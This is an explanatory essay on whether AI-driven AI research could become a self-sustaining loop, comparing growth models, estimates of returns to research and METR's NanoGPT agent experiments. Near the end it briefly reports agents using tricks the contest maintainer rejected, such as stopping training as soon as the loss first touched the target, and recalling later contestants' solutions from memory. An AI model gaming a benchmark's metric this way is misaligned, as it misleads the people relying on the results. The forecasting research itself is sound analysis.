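This guess depends on the scale. If capability were measured by the ECI score itself, each additional point would be a smaller percentage of the score as it rose, so the same straight line would give a falling elasticity and a negative superelasticity. The extra term therefore brings back the ambiguity that the loop gain avoids. The choice of capability scale can change whether capability accelerates, but not whether efficiency does.

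The guess also assumes that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments by Gundlach and colleagues which indicate that many algorithmic advances help large training runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works out how much this matters. With the compute growth that actually took place, Gundlach and colleagues' results imply a 21,400-fold gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2025, a doubling about every 7 months. For a training run held at 10^18 operations, the gain is 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months. (That is a very small run, and the figure would differ at another size.)

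In an extreme version, better algorithms help only until they outgrow the available compute. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might then design excellent methods that nobody had enough compute to use. Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected ever larger runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work well on small runs, as academic laboratories already do. Past progress at fixed compute might then underestimate what a determined search could achieve, though nobody has run that search at scale.

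### More copies or better researchers

Measuring progress by efficiency avoids the problem of units, because "half the compute" means the same thing on any scale. But it also narrows the model, because the AI researchers become more numerous without becoming more able. For this reason, Ord regards the standard model as a lower bound. He calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and thinks a real model of an intelligence explosion is still missing.

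A commenter on the LessWrong post *scaling laws vs individual differences* replied to the argument from diminishing returns that AI researchers can work in parallel, and that developers can copy what one system learns to all the others, whereas each human has to be taught separately. An AI system with human ability that ran a thousand times faster could do a thousand years of theoretical work in one year.

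But the standard model also assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one, which Tadepalli finds implausible. This assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is wrong, the model may not be a lower bound, because research output may grow much less than in proportion to the number of copies.

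Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* tries, speculatively, to separate quantity from quality. Its guess is that once AI matches the best human experts, a tenfold increase in effective compute could allow three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and performing about 1.2 standard deviations better, relative to the spread of ability within a profession. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute.

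On these guesses, ten times the effective compute gives three times as many copies running at 1.25 times the speed, or 3.75 times the labour. Quantity alone therefore gives an elasticity of about 0.57, well below the standard assumption of 1. To reach 1, improved quality would have to make each researcher about 2.7 times as productive. Redwood Research considers large gains from quality plausible, because the best research scientists at AI companies seem to make far better use of compute than the median ones. It also warns that returns might diminish sharply just beyond the human range, where there is no experience to go on.

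### Why Tadepalli's loop needs two kinds of progress

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, builds the difference between copies and ability into the growth model. In this model, research consists of many tasks. "Capability" is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and humans do the rest. "Efficiency" is how much work a given amount of compute yields on the tasks AI can do. Tadepalli holds the number of researchers and the compute for running AI fixed, and assumes that plentiful work on one task can only partly make up for scarce work on another.

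Total research therefore can't exceed the combined labour of humans and AI, however many tasks AI can do. It also can't exceed a limit set by the tasks left to humans, however much AI labour there is. The table gives total research as a multiple of what the humans could do alone, calculated with Tadepalli's formula and the paper's central value for how well tasks substitute for one another.

| | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
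|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour is 10 times human labour | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| AI labour is 1,000 times human labour | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises total research by only about a third, because the tasks left to humans hold up the rest. Economists call this the Baumol effect. In the top row, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 per cent adds nothing, because the same AI workers are spread over more tasks. Increasing both AI labour and the share of tasks it can do multiplies research more than two hundred times.

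Both limits apply to the loop. As AI technology improves, AI labour per chip rises and the human share of tasks shrinks, and both have to happen fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. The technology level has no natural units, so Tadepalli again uses ratios. The efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The capability returns are the same ratio for the upper bound set by the human tasks. Growth accelerates only if both exceed 1. The smaller of the two acts as the loop gain, so rapid progress on one can't compensate for slow progress on the other.

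Efficiency is the easier of the two to estimate. Tadepalli pools four estimates of how fast the compute needed for fixed tasks has fallen, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running models and the rest to studies of training. The pooled estimate is that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency doubled slightly more often than research effort, which puts the efficiency returns at 1.07.

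No one has a full list of research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, defined here as the length of task a model completes half the time. The method assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The share of research that AI can automate then depends on how many hours go into tasks of each length. Tadepalli assumes that this distribution follows a power law for tasks longer than a few hours, so each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. Fitting the power law to METR's own test tasks gives a fraction of about 60 per cent.

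The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. A test that holds compute fixed has to leave out the growth due to compute. At that pace, the human share of research work would shrink by about 69 per cent a year, which is 3.45 times the rate the loop needs.

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from plausible ranges and calculated the returns for each.

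| | Central estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli says this isn't the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the ranges were chosen to span the published evidence, which is poor. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations, and learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

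### How far to trust the estimates

The capability estimate of 3.45 is less secure than it looks because it is based on a very small sample. Only 15 of METR's tasks with measured human times are longer than four hours, and none is longer than 18.5 hours. The calculation extends the pattern in these tasks to projects that take weeks or months. If Tadepalli fits the curve to tasks longer than one hour instead, the fraction of remaining work automated per doubling falls from 60 to about 30 per cent, and the capability returns drop from 3.45 to about 1.4. The simulations include this possibility, which partly explains why their median is well below the central estimate.

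METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with a clear scope and automatic scoring. A model with a horizon of a week on such tasks might still fail at a two-day task that requires judging whether a confusing result is worth pursuing, yet the method counts that task as automated.

The estimated efficiency returns of 1.07 are only just high enough for acceleration in the model, and lowering them by about 6 per cent would prevent it. Treating experimental compute as a research input makes inputs grow faster and lowers the returns to 0.8. Using Forethought's 13-month doubling time for a small training run of fixed size would put them at about 0.74, although that figure concerns training and Tadepalli's model requires the efficiency of running AI. The staff figures also start in late 2022, while the data on the cost of running models cover April 2024 to November 2025. If efficiency progress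 has sped up since then, the true returns could be well above 1.

Tadepalli's categories also differ from ordinary usage. The model treats quality and cost as interchangeable within a task, so if one AI writes adequate code and its successor writes excellent code at the same cost, the improvement counts as a gain in efficiency. The objection about the first-year students therefore applies here too, on a smaller scale. An AI that was far better than any human at choosing research directions would count only as a cheaper source of ordinary choices, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

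The human share of tasks never reaches zero in the model, though some experts expect AI research to be close to fully automated within a few years. Full automation would remove the capability condition but not the efficiency condition, and would raise the share of existing simulations with self-sustaining acceleration only from 49 to 56 per cent. The efficiency of AI labour is therefore again the most important quantity to track, at least if Tadepalli's range for it is roughly right.

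### Narrow and broad capability

A single number for capability also doesn't show which abilities are improving. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability is part of the loop. A developer's AI could keep getting better at improving AI while making little progress at running a business or treating patients, and that lack of progress would not lower the loop gain.

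They think an acceleration in narrow capability is the more likely of the two in the near term. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, games and much of software development. A computer can also check much of algorithm design, for example by measuring whether a program trains a model to the target loss in less time. Ord makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, which has driven much recent progress by rewarding answers that a computer can verify. He thinks performance may plateau where no such check exists, even with unlimited effective compute.

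Suppose the loop gain is 1.2 and β is 1, so efficiency is heading for a singularity, but each doubling of efficiency halves the elasticity of broad capability with respect to efficiency. If this elasticity starts at 0.5, broad capability never rises by more than about 65 per cent, because the doublings add less and less outside AI research even as they come faster and faster.

The separation between narrow and broad progress may not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying only to score well on benchmarks might discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples or keep learning after release. Such a method could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Sceptics answer that most skills require real-world practice, that AI companies lack the data for it, and that learning more from each example can't fully replace that practice. Resolving this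 disagreement would take evidence about how well gains in checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones, and the loop gain doesn't provide any.

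## Estimating the strength of the loop from data

To estimate the loop gain, researchers need numbers for all three factors. The data on the returns to research, r, go back furthest, because people were improving algorithms long before AI could help them. Anyone who uses those data to forecast RSI must assume that improvements will be as hard for AI systems to find as they were for human researchers.

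The quickest method divides one growth rate by another. In Jones's model, A grows at a steady rate only when λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of A, so

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of research effort

If research effort grows by 20 per cent a year and efficiency grows by a steady 30 per cent, r is 30/20, or 1.5. Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 for efficiency returns is the same kind of ratio.

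The method misestimates r when growth isn't steady. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so the true r is 0.5. In a new field with plenty of easy gains left, efficiency (A) might grow by 40 per cent a year while research effort grows by 20 per cent. The ratio is then 2, four times the true value. The growth rate of A changes each year by a proportion equal to λ times the growth rate of effort, minus β times the growth rate of A. In this example it is falling at a rate of 30 per cent a year, so anyone with several years of data could see that progress was slowing. When progress is speeding up, the ratio understates r. A strong RSI loop would itself make growth unsteady, so the ratio would become less reliable when people most wanted to know r.

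Even on a perfectly steady path, the ratio gives only λ/β. An r of 2 could mean λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, or λ = 1 and β = 0.5. If AI did all the research on fixed compute and efficiency was growing at 100 per cent a year, the feedback equation would reach its singularity after ten years in the first case and two in the second.

### Returns in chess, vision and other software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared the growth ratio with more careful statistical methods. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers record how many Elo points each new version gains, and Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into savings in computing time. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on proposed changes.

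Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of only 0.825 for Stockfish by fitting Jones's equation to 255 measurements of the program's efficiency, allowing for random variation and sudden jumps. The fit gave a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 55 per cent a year, by that of the number of tests, 23 per cent, gives a much higher figure of 2.4, at which the loop would accelerate strongly.

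The two results differ because Stockfish wasn't on a steady path. With an r of 0.825, testing that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent. The program had been improving much faster than that, and estimating r from the ratio assumes that this pace could last. The fitted value has a standard error of 0.15, so the true r could be above 1. Developers may also run more tests when the research looks promising, in which case some of the apparent effect of testing on progress would run the other way.

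For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured research effort by counting the authors who published on each subject. The table compares the growth ratios with their fitted estimates. SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints. The range for chess is approximated from the standard error.

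| Field | Growth ratio | Fitted r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and the evidence for that estimate is weak. Another paper had remarked that better algorithms helped at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this remark with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and assumed that SAT algorithms had also doubled in efficiency every two years.

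Because there is only one growth rate per field, the results also depend on what the researchers assumed beforehand. Erdil and colleagues started from a wide distribution for r, with a median of 1 and a 90 per cent range from about 0.03 to 37. The data narrowed this range a great deal, but one growth rate can't show whether Jones's equation describes the field.

More data doesn't always solve that problem. Erdil and colleagues had 66 years of data for the American economy as a whole and estimated r at about 0.25. But research effort and productivity had risen so closely together that the 66 observations carried only about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. The data couldn't even rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. Most people have other reasons to think that research matters, but these don't give a precise value of r.

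Epoch AI's summary of the work for a wider audience, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, gives chess the most weight because it has the best data. With that weighting, the results are weak evidence against a self-sustaining loop, although Epoch AI still considers it very plausible that returns to software research exceed 1.

In its study of automated AI research, Forethought gives more weight to computer vision, which is much closer to modern AI than chess programming is. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and concludes that r is probably above 1. Forethought also mentions preliminary, unpublished work at Epoch AI that put the returns for language models at least as high. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to trust the good data from chess programming over the poor data from fields closer to modern AI.

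The vision estimate also depends on how researchers measure progress. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training image-recognition models doubled every 9 months. OpenAI, which tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, found a doubling time of 16 months. Using the slower rate with the same growth in research effort would lower r from 1.4 to about 0.8, which is below the threshold. This comparison is rough because the two studies cover somewhat different periods.

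Progress varies even more across other fields. Forethought cites doubling times of four to six months for machine translation and 25 days for the video game Dota, both from short and rough analyses. In a broad survey of computer algorithms, nearly half of the families studied had barely improved in decades. We can't estimate r from these figures without matching data on research effort, but they show how much an estimate for AI depends on which field is used as a guide.

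### A simulation in which the returns run out

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate how far progress would go if AI took over AI research completely. They assume that a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They hold compute fixed and simulate the loop many times, drawing the inputs from wide ranges.

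The first input is the jump in the pace of software progress when the AI researchers start work. In a survey of five researchers, estimates of the total effect implied a tenfold jump, while separate estimates for each source of speed-up implied a 28-fold jump. A simple economic model gave a 15-fold jump. Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easier discoveries.

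The second input determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down. Forethought calls it the returns to software research. It also includes the effect of better software on research effort, so in the terms used here it is an estimate of the loop gain. Forethought again starts from computer vision and makes five adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
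| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick easy gains at ever larger scales | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The final value depends heavily on judgement. The first adjustment doubles the estimate, a factor Forethought chose as a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. The fourth adjustment is the ratio of the two doubling times for image recognition. Forethought uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6 to reflect the uncertainty, and about 60 per cent of the draws from this range are above 1.

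The third input is the distance to the limits of software, or how much more efficient AI training could ever become. Forethought estimates this at 6 to 16 factors of ten. Each time software efficiency doubles, the simulation subtracts a fixed amount from the returns, so they reach zero at the limit. Every run therefore ends in a slowdown, but the runs differ in how much progress comes before it.

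In 57 per cent of the runs, AI advances within one year by at least as much as it would in three years at recent rates, and in 18 per cent by at least as much as in ten years. The shares for the same advances within four months are 41 and 12 per cent. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so with compute fixed, three years of overall progress require six years of software progress.

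Much of this comes from the initial jump. With the median inputs, software progress starts at eight times its old pace, which is more than the sixfold average needed to fit three years of overall progress into one. Each doubling of software at first takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before. The change is this small because of a fourth input, which sets how well many researchers can work in parallel. The returns fall from 1.2 to 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit, counted in doublings, and progress slows from then on. A large temporary speed-up is therefore likely in this model even when the loop contributes little. Fitting ten years of progress into one would take an average of twenty times the old pace, which requires a larger initial jump, stronger feedback or both.

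The main objection is that nobody knows where the limits are. Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, and assumes that training the first AI able to take over the research would take about 10^28. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be a 10,000-fold gain, which Forethought widens to a range of 100-fold to a million-fold. It adds further gains for ways AI might learn better than a brain, such as learning from much more data than a person sees in a lifetime, which might bring a gain of between 10-fold and 100,000-fold.

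Together, these further gains amount to between 4 and 14 factors of ten, and Forethought cuts the upper figure to 10 because some of them may overlap. Forethought acknowledges that this part of the analysis involves guesswork. Even the low end of the full range, a million-fold improvement, far exceeds the 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for the seven years to 2026. Forethought notes that two sceptics, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one factor of ten.

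The guess about limits also affects the starting value of the returns. The last adjustment in the table, from 1.7 to 1.2, assumes that software is about ten factors of ten from its limit and will use up three of them by 2030. If the limit were only five factors of ten away, the adjustment would instead lower the returns to about 0.7, and progress would start to slow immediately after the initial jump.

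### A calibration for today's models

Cunningham and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether AI already helps research enough to keep progress accelerating. They calculate r from growth rates and take the elasticity of capability to efficiency from Epoch AI's data. They then work out how large the remaining factor, the elasticity of research effort to capability, would have to be to sustain an acceleration.

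They estimate r by dividing growth in algorithmic efficiency by growth in research effort. Efficiency roughly triples each year. Research effort combines staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, with each input's growth weighted by its share of spending. The justification is that a company trying to get the most research for its money would buy each input until another dollar spent on it added as much research as a dollar spent on any other. The spending shares then equal the elasticities.

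The number of staff at the leading companies grows two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort also triples. Because growth is expressed here as a yearly multiple, r is the ratio of the logarithms, ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

The elasticity of capability to efficiency is about 6.5 when capability is the exponential of the ECI score. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is then

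1 × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × 6.5 > 1

The missing elasticity has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the ECI must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

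Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at the time found no clear gain in engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent per point, which makes the loop gain about 0.56, well below 1.

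Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because engineers reported it themselves and it covers only their own work, while research also depends on compute. Both problems imply that the true loop gain is lower than 0.56.

But averaging over 16 points could hide a stronger loop today. If all of the gain had come from the last eight points, the recent return would be about 17 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining now but could become so soon.

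### Changing the inputs

Small changes to the inputs can reverse this conclusion. The next table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula to other values, in calculations they did not publish. Each row assumes a different growth rate for algorithmic efficiency and keeps their figures for research effort and the elasticity of capability. The last two columns give the loop gain if AI has made research four times or twice as productive over the same 16 points.

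| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Gain needed per ECI point | Loop gain, fourfold | Loop gain, twofold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9.4% | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7.3% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point. A fourfold productivity gain, or about 9 per cent per point, is then enough for self-sustaining acceleration. With only a twofold gain, or about 4 per cent per point, the loop is again too weak. The twofold figure is a realistic alternative, since technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

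All four growth rates come from published estimates, but they measure different things. The threefold estimate, from Ho and colleagues (2024), covers only pretraining and uses language models from 2012 to 2023. Its central doubling time is about 8 months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. That range alone would put r between about 0.5 and 1.5 in this calibration.

Whitfill and colleagues (2025) put the growth at 3.5 times a year for the whole process of building a model, including training after pretraining. The tenfold estimate, by Anson Ho (2026) of Epoch AI, also covers the whole process. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, uses benchmark scores to estimate growth of about six times a year.

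The wider estimates are more relevant to the loop, because AI researchers can improve every stage of training. They are also less certain, because developers have published little about their models' training compute since 2024, and an error in the compute figure causes an error in the estimated efficiency. If outsiders underestimate a model's compute, they will credit better algorithms with gains that came from extra compute. The estimates also depend on the size of the training run, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

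Raising the growth rate of efficiency while leaving research effort unchanged is also questionable, because efficiency may be growing faster as a result of companies putting more into research, including more AI labour. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left AI labour out of their calculation because its share of spending was unknown and probably still small, and because their efficiency estimate dates from 2024.

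That choice is reasonable for the threefold estimate but harder to defend for the newer tenfold one. If AI coding had taken just 5 per cent of research spending while growing at that pace, total research effort would have grown about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. With efficiency growing tenfold and productivity up fourfold, the loop gain falls below 1 once research effort grows more than about 3.7-fold a year. The case for self-sustaining acceleration in the bottom row of the table is therefore fragile even if the tenfold estimate is right.

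The growth ratio could also understate r if efficiency growth has been speeding up, because AI would then be off the steady path. Correcting for this would require a series of efficiency estimates made the same way over several years. Comparing a threefold estimate from 2024 with a tenfold one from 2026 would not work, because the two cover different stages of training.

### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

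Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he credits the model by Cunningham and colleagues but concludes that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which corresponds to a loop gain between 0.1 and 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' own figures imply a gain of 0.56, at which the loop would need to be only 1.8 times as strong.

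The size of the productivity gain could explain a difference this large. With r at 1 and the capability elasticity at 6.5, a loop gain between 0.1 and 0.2 means that each ECI point adds only about 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. The low end of METR's survey, a productivity gain of 1.4 times over 16 points, is 2.1 per cent per point. At that rate, the loop would have to be about seven times as strong to reach a loop gain of 1.

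A fourfold gain can also give a figure in Naam's range if it applies only to human work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If human work accounts for a third of research effort and AI makes it four times as productive, total effort rises by only about 60 per cent. This is 2.9 per cent per point, and the loop would have to be about five times as strong.

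Naam's figure is plausible, but other plausible inputs put the loop much closer to the threshold. If the fourfold gain applies only to human work and efficiency grows tenfold a year, the loop gain is about 0.4 and would have to be two and a half times as large to reach the threshold. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that the loop is still below the threshold than any estimate of how far below. Naam still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

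AI companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing figures they already have, such as the training compute of recent models and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. The effect of better models on research effort is harder to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity.

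## Measuring how quickly AI research agents meet diminishing returns

Until someone runs such a trial, the most direct evidence comes from a simpler test. The tester gives an AI agent (a model that can write code, run experiments and act on the results by itself) a research problem and a budget, then plots the improvement the agent finds against how much of the budget it has used.

These curves usually flatten. Suppose an agent has to shorten a training run that takes 100 seconds, and the time is proportional to total spending to the power −0.05. Getting from 100 to 90 seconds multiplies total spending by about 8, getting from 90 to 80 by another 10.5, and getting from 80 to 70 by another 14.

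A better model may shift the whole curve. The agent might then reach every mark for half the money, but the multiples would still be 8, 10.5 and 14. A better model may also make the curve steeper. With an exponent of −0.10, the multiples would be only about 2.9, 3.2 and 3.8. The strength of the feedback loop depends on how the curve changes in these ways from one model to the next. A single model's curve shows how soon that model runs out of improvements it can find, and every model's curve could flatten even in an accelerating loop.

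### Agents against humans on NanoGPT

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 AI chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) used the contest to measure an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and human researchers would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than the humans on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

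To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8 per cent of the training time, or 14 hours for each 1 per cent. An AI model's estimates for the other records, scaled up to match the interviews, gave about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, a 1 per cent speed-up costs roughly $2,500.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each and five days to improve on a record from March 2026. It chose a late record because some models, when started from a 2024 one, had reused later contestants' ideas from memory. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR timed their solutions again. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speed-up of about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. Their horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work:

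| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human work is 2.5 times cheaper than METR's main estimate, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks 27-fold and falls below GPT-5.5's. The horizon is therefore an unreliable way to rank models, although the speed-ups don't depend on the price of human work. The comparison also includes computing costs for the agents but not for the humans. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most agent runs, and METR thinks a more economical set-up would reduce costs but not lead to much larger improvements.

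Some of the gains were also of little use. The contest's maintainer would accept changes worth about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster data loading but rejected tricks such as stopping training as soon as the loss first reached the target, and called much of the work "fiddling with knobs".

The difference between older and newer models matters more for RSI than these modest totals. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stalled early, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with each doubling adding a roughly similar gain. The newer models' curves are steeper and higher. Each model was run only once, on one problem, so luck could explain part of the difference.

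METR's data on the human contestants show that, as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, each further 1 per cent improvement took about the same amount of labour. This implies that β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find, is surprisingly close to zero. Taken at face value, that would make the returns to research enormous, but METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. In the contest's first months, when contributors mostly brought in techniques that others had already developed, a 1 per cent improvement cost only about $200.

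### Why agents start fast and then stall

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to an orchard where a person and a robot pick apples. The robot is cheaper to run but reaches only the lower branches. If h is the share of improvements within an agent's reach, the share still unpicked is

h e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find improvements. Humans and agents both work on the low apples, but only humans work on the high ones.

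Suppose that 40 per cent of the improvements are within the agent's reach. Each $100 spent on humans finds about 1 per cent of whatever remains, and each $100 spent on the agent finds about 5 per cent of what remains within its reach. With these invented figures, the totals found are:

| Spending | Humans alone | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 18% | 25% |
| $4,400 | 36% | 36% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 40% |
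| $20,000 | 86% | 40% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is $4,400. Doubling its budget from $10,000 to $20,000 barely improves the result, whereas spending the same money on humans improves it by another 23 per cent. So even if one agent is as good as one human, two agents may not be as good as two humans. The cheapest plan is to use the agent for roughly the first $2,000 and then switch to humans, who improve the result at the same proportional rate as before. In this version of the model, a new generation of agents brings a one-time jump but no lasting acceleration.

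Much of the evidence from early 2026 fits this pattern. Cunningham and Shetty cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program in two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut training time by 11 per cent. Karpathy called the gains real but not groundbreaking. In the NanoGPT contest, two early AI contributions gave speed-ups of about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent, while Muon, a training method invented by humans, gave 21 per cent.

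But when agents improve AI itself, the improvements they find make the next generation more capable. Progress sustains itself if each gain in capability lets agents find enough new improvements to produce a larger gain in the next generation. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the present limit, and we can't infer that number from a flattening curve for today's agents.

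The limit on what AI can solve can move quickly, as it did in mathematics. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao describing AI as good at "knocking off the easiest" of a long list of open problems, with about fifty solved and about six hundred left. Later in 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Smith (2026), *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, expects AI research to go the same way because it also rewards persistence and connecting distant ideas. The analogy is best for research whose results a computer can check easily.

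### Which axis to use

Diminishing returns are central to Naam's case against a runaway loop. He argues that impressive AI results conceal them, and that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. In Smith's summary of the argument, each increase in capability should speed up research less than the one before.

Curves of returns to spending change shape with the axes, as capability curves do. The newer NanoGPT agents' progress is roughly a straight line if each step along the horizontal axis doubles the spending, but it bends sharply if each step adds $1,000. The vertical axis matters just as much. An exponent fitted to the seconds saved will differ from one fitted to the seconds remaining, even though both describe the same runs.

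In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design experiments and learn from the results, a skill they call experimental research taste. The eight tasks were open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test proposed experiments, and the same coding agent ran them for every participant, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

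Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, meaning it typically needed less than half as much to match their best result. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied greatly between tasks. Across successive leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

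The models' final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. At these rates, compute efficiency rises almost 30-fold in the time it takes the relative score to double, even though both measures come from the same runs. Where a curve is nearly flat, reaching a slightly higher score takes far more computing, so a model that scores slightly higher can count as far more efficient.

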